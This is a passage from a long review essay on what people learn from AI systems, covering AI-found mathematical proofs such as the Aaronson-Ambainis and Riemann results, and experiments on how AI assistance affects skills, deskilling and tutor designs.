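About 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach in writing. Some of the others may have understood the rule without writing it down. Still, the result suggests that a useful strategy can spread even when many of the people using it can't explain it. The rule was also much simpler than the ideas in Go.

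### A proof that four people explained

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 2026, with much harder material and much less time. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, some with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that almost no human had understood any of the proofs yet. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper on it "impossible to read" without AI help. It didn't explain why its methods should work, and she had to ask an AI model to assemble one of its main claims from statements scattered through the text.

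Another proof, a month later, was easier to learn from. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers could be than ordinary ones on random data. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after looking at the data *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the data, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit substantially influences its value.

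An ordinary computer could use this fact to imitate the quantum one. It would look up the influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat with the next influential bit until the polynomial was nearly constant. It would then know the answer for most inputs, and the number of bits it had looked up would be at most some fixed power of *T*. An exponential quantum speed-up is therefore impossible for this kind of problem.

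PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced on 6 November that the start-up Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to find a proof. The proof has a complete Lean version. The company had also given it to four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who published an explanation the next day. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) write that they "worked to understand it", with help from Anthropic's public models. They organise the proof into four main steps and connect each to mathematics that specialists already knew. They accept a weaker numerical result to make the ideas clearer.

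Nobody has tested these four mathematicians on unseen problems, the way Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters. But the mathematicians' paper compares average-case and worst-case versions of one inequality and relates it to an earlier conjecture by others, which would have been hard for people who had only checked the steps. Simplifying a proof by accepting a weaker result also requires knowing which parts are essential.

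When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof. He says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture, and trusts the result because of the Lean certificate and the human experts who have gone through the proof. This puts him in the position of Hardwig's layperson, though his trust ultimately rests on people who can defend the argument. He also wonders when, if ever, mathematicians will have time to digest so many results.

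### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a simple estimate by at most about the square root of *x* times a logarithmic factor.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary mathematical language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports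 his estimate that a written version would take about 60,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages a day would need over eight years to finish it. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so it may contain a much shorter one.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 helps show what is missing. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros lie off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore depend on something their function lacks. A mathematician who understood the new proof could say where it would fail for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, but a proof-checker can confirm every line without identifying that point.

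Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to a move in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. The comparison fits the surprise, but Go players could see the move on the board and follow its consequences through the rest of the game, while mathematicians have so far had much less to work with. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, from Plus Maths, reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof. They clearly want to understand it, but two weeks is very little time for a proof of this length.

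### Thurston's empty field and Tao's helicopter

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that definition, AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof", because the theorem is true and mathematicians can safely build on it. The definition does distinguish the two November results, though, since Blanc and colleagues made the Aaronson-Ambainis proof meet it.

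Mathematicians have disagreed about computer proofs since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston (1994) wrote that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

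Thurston had learned this partly from his own career. As a young man, he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, and some advised their students to avoid it because he was using up its open problems. He concluded that his papers had given people results without enough of the thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people his methods, and many of them went on to prove theorems of their own. His work on foliations is an early example, without machines, of what can happen when someone solves a field's problems faster than others can absorb the solutions.

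In a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination, so that they miss the benefits of the journey. Schliesser interprets this as a trade-off between getting the truth and learning about the surrounding landscape, including which tools work where. The experts who explained the Aaronson-Ambainis proof show that people can retrace part of the route afterwards. But they reconstructed only the argument, not the failed attempts that came before it, which often teach mathematicians why an easier approach won't work.

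In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, absorbing it into other mathematicians' work, and putting it into textbooks in its best form. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI has sped up the first two so much that he expects proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explanation. He also proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it.

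Tao warns that AI could also make explanations too smooth. In human papers, readers can tell from an apology or an unusually careful lemma where the author had difficulty, and so where to slow down. When Tao was young, Jean Bourgain's papers frustrated him, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through them. Tao is an exceptionally able reader, though, and others may have given up. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that being hard to follow doesn't make a bad explanation good.

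### Why some machine discoveries were easier to learn

In the successful cases, somebody worked to make the discovery learnable. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of the concepts and built puzzles from a few of the rest. Blanc and colleagues rewrote a proof. Go players had programs they could use to analyze any position, as often as they liked. The Riemann proof had no such help, and the paper Moshkovitz read was so badly written that decades of expertise were not enough to understand it.

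The learners were also already near the top of their fields. Grandmasters could learn from a list of moves because they knew how to read it, just as the nurse in the earlier example could learn from one sentence about a patient's dose. The experts on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture recognised ideas from their own field in the proof. A beginner with the same materials would have learned much less, so we can infer little from these results about what the public can learn from advanced AI.

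Brinkmann and colleagues add that people must be able to see that a new strategy is better. They contrast Go and chess, where winning makes this obvious, with AlphaFold, whose predictions biologists use constantly but whose success has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. Relying on a system does not guarantee that people will learn from it.

Go professionals also needed time to learn, and kept improving for nearly two years after they got a strong program. That is a reason not to assume that the failure to understand the Riemann proof will last, especially since AI can help explain it. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took four experts three weeks to explain, explaining them all would take about 86 person-years, which a worldwide profession could manage. But only a few people have the right background for each result, AI systems may produce new ones faster, and the Riemann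 proof could take far longer.

None of this let people catch up with the machines. The grandmasters would still lose to AlphaZero, and understanding chess better hasn't restored the human contribution to human-machine teams. The selection of concepts also makes the chess result look more general than it is. The result shows that people can learn some of what a stronger system has discovered, but not how much of the rest they could learn.

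The number of people who can explain such results may also shrink. Experts and graduate students had built research programmes around the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, proving special cases and learning which methods failed. Students have less reason to spend years on a problem like that if they expect an AI system to solve it first.

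## What happens to people's own ability when AI help is taken away

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves to learn from them. Most people use AI to get work done, and whatever they learn is a side effect. Researchers measure that side effect by letting some people use AI for a while, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates four things that such studies can easily confuse: the help a system offers, the thinking its user actually does, the work that results, and the change in the user's unassisted ability. Fan writes the change in ability as

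ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what the person can do alone before a period of using AI, and K₁ is what they can do alone afterwards, ideally after a delay and on new problems.

Salomon and colleagues had already pointed out that good assisted work doesn't show that K₁ is higher than K₀. Fan also stresses that the help on offer doesn't determine how much a person thinks. Experimenters who assign the help at random therefore still don't control how much thinking people do. A student whose tutor gives only hints may click through them until the answer is obvious, while a student whose chatbot gives full answers may solve the problem first and use the chatbot to check.

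Fan also distinguishes people who are using an ability they already have from people who are still developing one. An experienced programmer can do both on the same day if the job requires an unfamiliar tool.

### Fractions with a disappearing assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Just over half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

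People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They skipped 20% of these problems, while the control group skipped 11%.

Much of that gap may come from a flaw in the design. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. After all the exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only six of its 191. The control group had therefore lost many of its weakest members, and would probably have done better even if the assistant had no effect. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran the experiment again.

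In the replication, 667 people did three easy problems before anyone had AI, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. This time the two groups lost similar shares of their members. The control group also had a sidebar that disappeared, though it showed only solutions they had already seen. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance but is about a third of the original one. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

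The last experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admission test. After only five questions with the assistant, people solved 76% of the next three on their own, compared with 89% for the control group. They skipped 8% of those three questions, compared with 1% for the control group.

In the replication, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the 12% who hadn't used the assistant solved 89%.

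People chose how to use the assistant, so the differences between these groups needn't be its effects. Those who ignored it got the same practice as the control group and still scored 12 points higher. They were presumably better at fractions or more determined from the start, although this didn't show on the three easy problems. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been a little weaker, but that doesn't account for the whole result. If the assistant made no difference to anyone else, and the two randomly assigned groups would have scored the same without it, then the people who asked for answers would have scored about 75% on their own, about ten points higher than they did with it.

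It is less clear what they lost. They had missed practice on up to 11 problems. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed to lose a good assistant and had no reason to try hard without it. The control group lost a sidebar too, but this controls for annoyance only partly, because the sidebar listed solutions they had already read and they were unlikely to miss it much. Everyone took the test straight away, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would have lasted even a day.

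### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people with a more obvious reason to learn. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

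In early pilots on another recruitment platform, 25% to 35% of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin checked recordings of participants' screens.

The programmers without AI averaged about two-thirds of the marks and those with it about half, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user only one. Some of these errors can't be fixed without learning how Trio works, so people who ran into fewer of them probably learned less.

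The recordings also let Shen and Tamkin sort the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
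| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI, and took only a couple of minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score, which suggests that effort helps only if it involves thinking about the code. But the groups are very small, the 86% comes from two people, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a group. They also told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. A programmer who needed Trio for work the following week might have asked the same assistant for more explanations.

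### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students who had been allowed to use AI did better on a later test without it. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI. Those who had been allowed it scored 63.5% and the others 56.3%, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

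A week later, the students came back, unaware that they would face another test. Those who had been allowed AI were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, and graders rated their new, unaided essays 0.24 higher. Both results favor the AI group, but each could be due to chance. Students in that group were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on who identified them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

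Time may partly explain the contrast with the programmers. Both groups of students spent nearly all of the 35 minutes working, so AI didn't shorten their studying. Students with AI spent a smaller share of the time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The students also had a reason to learn, because each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes.

The results may also depend on what people were trying to learn. A student can pick up facts about carbon capture from a good explanation, but most people need to do fractions to get better at them. When an assistant takes over the writing, the student has more time for the explanation, whereas a student whose assistant does the fractions has nothing left to practise. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in several ways at once.

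Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students who used it only to explain things kept most of their lead on the later test. Those who had it do the work handed in first essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later, without AI, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. The pattern resembles what Shen and Tamkin found, but only about half a dozen students used ChatGPT purely in this way.

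Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials that tested people without AI afterwards and, in contrast to the results for fractions and the programmers, found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those trials used systems designed to teach, so the average is better evidence of what AI help can do than of what an ordinary chatbot usually does.

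### Learning less and forgetting more

A slower rate of improvement can look like a loss of ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested 124 American graduates on puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and the end, but during the middle 20 minutes some could press a button that revealed where one object belonged. The "AI" was simulated and always right, and each press took either 0.1 or 0.18 off the one point earned for solving a puzzle.

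People without the button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the expensive button and 1.32 for those with the cheap one. The difference between the cheap-button group and the group without a button is significant only under a lenient statistical test. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-button group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without a button.

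People who worked for longer before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for this, how often people asked made no detectable difference to their improvement. This supports Fan's emphasis on the thinking a person does, although people who persist with a puzzle may also learn puzzles quickly.

All three groups got better, so the button at most slowed their learning. The programmers didn't know Trio beforehand, so they couldn't have lost that knowledge either. AI help harms beginners mostly by taking away practice they would otherwise have had.

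That cost may take time to appear. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 business students to study topics in AI with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later, a much longer delay than in most such experiments. The ChatGPT group scored substantially lower, 57.5% compared with 68.5%. But the reported statistics suggest that only about 85 of the 120 students took the test, and those who missed it may have differed between the groups. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, reports that ChatGPT also sped up the initial studying, so some students may have remembered less simply because they had studied for less time. That couldn't have happened in the Middlebury experiment.

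### Doctors who already had the skill

To find out whether people lose an ability, researchers have to study those who already have it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

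Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

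If AI caused the fall, about six in every hundred patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Budzyń, was surprised by the result and told Fortune that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the reason (Rogelberg, 2025). But Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. A busier schedule, for example, could also have made doctors miss more adenomas. The study didn't include similar centres without the software, so it can't show whether detection was falling there too.

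Other evidence about professionals is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats the results of a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see why the assistant's draft was better than their own, as the grandmasters could with AlphaZero's moves. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that routine use of AI makes experts worse, but the Polish result is worrying enough that hospitals should keep measuring doctors' unaided performance.

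### What happens outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show how years of AI use would affect people's abilities. Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations, but as Fan points out, the records don't include a later test of what the user can do alone. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding or improving people's skills across a whole population.

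There are some larger studies of school students. Fan's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from 3.2 million interactions on an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised tests at problems AI could easily solve, relative to problems it couldn't. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the problems AI could easily solve rose by 85% relative to the others. A harder syllabus or a year of missed schooling should have affected both kinds of test in the same direction. The best explanation is that students used AI when they were unsupervised, and learned less. But the data don't show which students used it or how.

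David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Homework scores rose after students started using AI, but closed-book exam scores fell. The Decoder reports a loss of about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. For students who had used it for at least two years, PPC Land reports a loss of 1.5 standard deviations on the entrance exam for upper secondary school. That loss is suspiciously large, at more than twice the effect in Barcaui's experiment.

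The researchers had to infer these effects by comparing students who started using AI at different times. If students turn to AI when they begin to fall behind, some of the later decline would have happened anyway. According to Contractor and Reyes, though, the losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, and AI users did just as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework. This makes the result more believable, and it fits the smaller experiments, which suggest that people learn less when AI lets them skip the work.

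### Whether it is fair to test people without the tool

People who expect to have AI for the rest of their lives may think it doesn't matter how well they do without it, just as we don't judge cyclists by how fast they can run. Clark and Chalmers made a similar argument about a calculator that is always at hand, and it is stronger now that most people carry AI on their phones.

Trattner separates the immediate drop in performance when a tool is removed from the lasting effect of having used it, much as Salomon and colleagues separated effects with a tool from effects of it. A large immediate drop shows only that the tool was useful, so the drop after the sidebar vanished doesn't prove harm. A comparison with a control group is less open to this objection, because both groups take the same test without the tool. Trattner also wants researchers to specify which ordinary aids, such as a web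 search, people may use in the later test. A person who can't recall a fact but can quickly find and check it has an ability that a closed-book test misses.

But a defender of delegation can accept that the comparison is fair and still ask why unaided ability matters. Liu and colleagues answer that people need to learn fractions before algebra, even if they will never again divide fractions by hand. This is a good reason to protect children's practice, but it applies less to the adults in the experiments, most of whom had finished with algebra long ago. The decline in those adults' willingness to keep trying might matter more if it also occurred on tasks they would never give to AI, but the experiments included no such tasks.

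Shen and Tamkin give a reason that applies to working adults. Programmers increasingly supervise AI-written code and need to be able to tell when it is wrong. On this view, AI weakened the skill its users will need most. Like Karpathy's case for understanding software, this reason holds only as long as AI keeps making such mistakes.

Researchers could test this while letting everyone keep the assistant. They could plant errors in its answers and see whether people who had learned with AI caught fewer than people who had learned without it. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come close, but people answered them without the assistant. The same test would also work for the colonoscopy software. If a clinic will always use the software, patients need to know how many adenomas the doctor and the software find together, and whether the doctor still notices the ones the software misses.

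## Which designs leave the thinking with the person

In most of those experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI for answers or explanations. Those who asked for explanations usually learned more, but they may already have been more motivated or more able. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to assistants that help in different ways.

### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

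*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind, with nearly a thousand students. In each of four sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised it and then took a closed-book exam with problems very like the practice ones. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT-4, either as a plain assistant much like ChatGPT or as a tutor instructed to give hints and never the full solution.

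An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for one problem, in which students find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked the plain assistant for the answer would usually get it. The tutor would ask what the student had tried and, if the student hadn't started, what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a list of likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 when it is 2/3.

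| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain assistant | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with books and notes, the plain assistant raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

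Students who used the tutor did more than twice as well during practice as students with only books, but no better in the exam, though they believed they had done better. This doesn't prove that hints help people learn, or that the tutor was harmless. The margin of error allows for anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, and the exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows what the students remembered a month later.

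It is also unclear whether the hints prevented the harm. The tutor had the right answers and the teachers' notes, while the plain assistant, when asked for the answer, got it right only 51% of the time. The tutor may have avoided the harm just by not misleading anyone. But Bastani and colleagues found that the plain assistant's errors of logic lowered practice scores and had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. They concluded that students were copying answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. Copying probably explains most of the harm. In the same analysis, though, the loss was 3.5 percentage points on problems the assistant always got right, compared with 5.4 overall, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Today's models would solve nearly all of these problems, so they would mislead fewer students but give students even more reason to copy.

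### Feedback on the person's own attempt

A different design lets the person do the whole task and has the AI comment afterwards. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, about three times the average gain from human tutoring programmes. However, gains are usually bigger on a test of one trained skill than on a school exam. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people while leaving all of the practice to them.

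Leaving more to the person isn't always better, though. In a semester-long trial that Fan also describes, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the AI feedback given to 329 students. The feedback told students what to change, prompted them to reflect on their work, or did both. Students who got directions had about three times the odds of revising. The mixture did best, but even then only 27.5% revised. Fan's explanation is that novices often don't know how to turn a reflective question into a change. For example, a student asked "Is your argument convincing?" may think it is and see nothing to change.

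The trial shows that purely reflective prompts often fail to get students to do anything, which is a serious fault in a teaching tool. But we can't tell from the number of revisions which kind of feedback taught students more, because a student can follow an instruction to move a paragraph without learning why it belongs somewhere else.

### Three classroom trials that disagree

Classroom trials have found a gain, almost no effect and a loss. The gain came from a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone (Google DeepMind, 2026; *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). For eight weeks, half of the classrooms spent about half of their mathematics lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions. The teacher introduced each lesson, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and then the class discussed what they had learned. These classrooms finished 0.26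 standard deviations ahead of the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports on two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers, appeared beside each exercise. Students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

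Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the estimate was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance. Students with access were also much less active in the course's online system, by 0.90 standard deviations.

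The simplest explanation for the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is that students in Sierra Leone used the AI more. Classrooms there averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, and only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. In Tennessee, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies like "idk". The Tennessee trial is therefore a good test of making an AI tutor available, but it shows very little about what students would learn from talking to one.

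People who do use an AI tutor can learn a lot. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. But more use doesn't guarantee more learning. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues assigned elementary-school students to use an AI reading platform alone or with a human tutor beside them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the human tutors increased students' use of the platform but not their achievement.

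Teachers probably account for much of the students' use of Gemini in Sierra Leone. They planned each lesson around it and wrote the first prompts, whereas a student in Tennessee could finish every exercise without opening the chat. Google says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. The control classrooms had neither the AI nor the new lesson format, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Sierra Leone is also short of qualified teachers, while many control students in Tennessee had other practice software, so a gain over the control group was easier to achieve in Sierra Leone.

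In Sierra Leone, students who started with stronger mathematics gained more. The estimates imply that a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, similar to the remedial students in Tennessee. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that a tutor that teaches by asking questions suits people who can already answer some of them.

None of this explains the Maryland result, because the students there were older and had already got into university. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that just 15% of students in the study used the tutor. If it harmed only those students, they would have had to do more than a standard deviation worse on average to account for the overall result, which is hard to believe of a study assistant. Offering the tutor may have changed how instructors taught or how whole classes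 behaved, or the sections may have differed by chance, since there were only 30 instructors. Either way, the trial is weak evidence that talking to an AI tutor makes students learn less.

In a much larger university trial, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*) let instructors design AI help for their own courses, mostly in applied mathematics and data analysis. The designs included exam practice, coaches that asked Socratic questions, and simulated clients whom students had to interview. Among 7,200 students, scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes, which fits the Sierra Leone findings. But they didn't compare these designs with a standard tutor in the same courses, and they say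 the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

### Why a harder way of practising might teach more

Designers who make an AI withhold answers usually have a theory of learning in mind. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder but make learning last longer. Examples include recalling something from memory and finding and correcting one's own mistakes. The reviews built into *Quantum Country* rely on recall.

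To solve the problem about parallel lines, a student has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope, work out that slope, and fit the new line to the point. The exam requires the same steps with different numbers. A student who copies the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, has practised none of these steps, while one who gets stuck and receives a hint has at least tried to remember the rule about slopes. On this theory, people learn partly by struggling, so an assistant that prevents the struggle also prevents some of the learning.

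A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Alsaiari's students often did nothing when they were given only reflective questions. Trattner similarly warns against assuming that people learn more whenever an interface makes them do more, since the extra work has to be practice at something they will need later.

The trials fit this theory but don't establish it because, as Fan points out, researchers randomly assigned the tools, not how students thought. A tutor that gives hints may lead students to recall more, but it may also be more accurate, keep them working longer, or be more pleasant to use.

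*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating effort from help. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district practised for one class period on a platform with videos and exercises. Half had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. In a separate split, half had an AI tutor that led them through their mistakes step by step, while the others saw a worked solution. A week later everyone took a short test.

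Among students without the AI, the three-in-a-row rule led them to complete nearly five more questions on the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row by almost 29 percentage points. The rule made no detectable difference to scores on the test a week later. Students with the AI completed fewer questions but were more likely to get the next one right after a mistake. Among students who had to follow the rule, those with the AI scored about three points higher on a question about the first exercise, a barely statistically significant difference. So extra effort alone didn't detectably help, and what students did after a mistake may have mattered more, which is still compatible with the Bjorks' theory.

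Another trial is harder to reconcile with the idea that early struggle always helps. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam with an AI tutor throughout, with the tutor only after reading by themselves, or with only the textbook. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The session lasted only 25 minutes, though, so reading first also left less time with a tutor that was evidently useful. The result is still a good reason not to delay help on principle, especially for people who are new to a subject and have nothing yet to recall.

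### Whether people choose the help that teaches

In the Turkish trial, a teacher and an assistant watched the room to make sure nobody opened another website. Without supervision, a student who tires of hints can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot in seconds, so a design that works in a supervised classroom may do little elsewhere.

Many people take the answer when an assistant will give it to them. In Turkey, students with the plain assistant most often just asked for the answer, as did 61% of the adults in the fractions experiment. Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, which classed about 47% as "Direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Some of those students may have only wanted help with a task like formatting a bibliography, so the figure doesn't show how often students avoided learning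 something.

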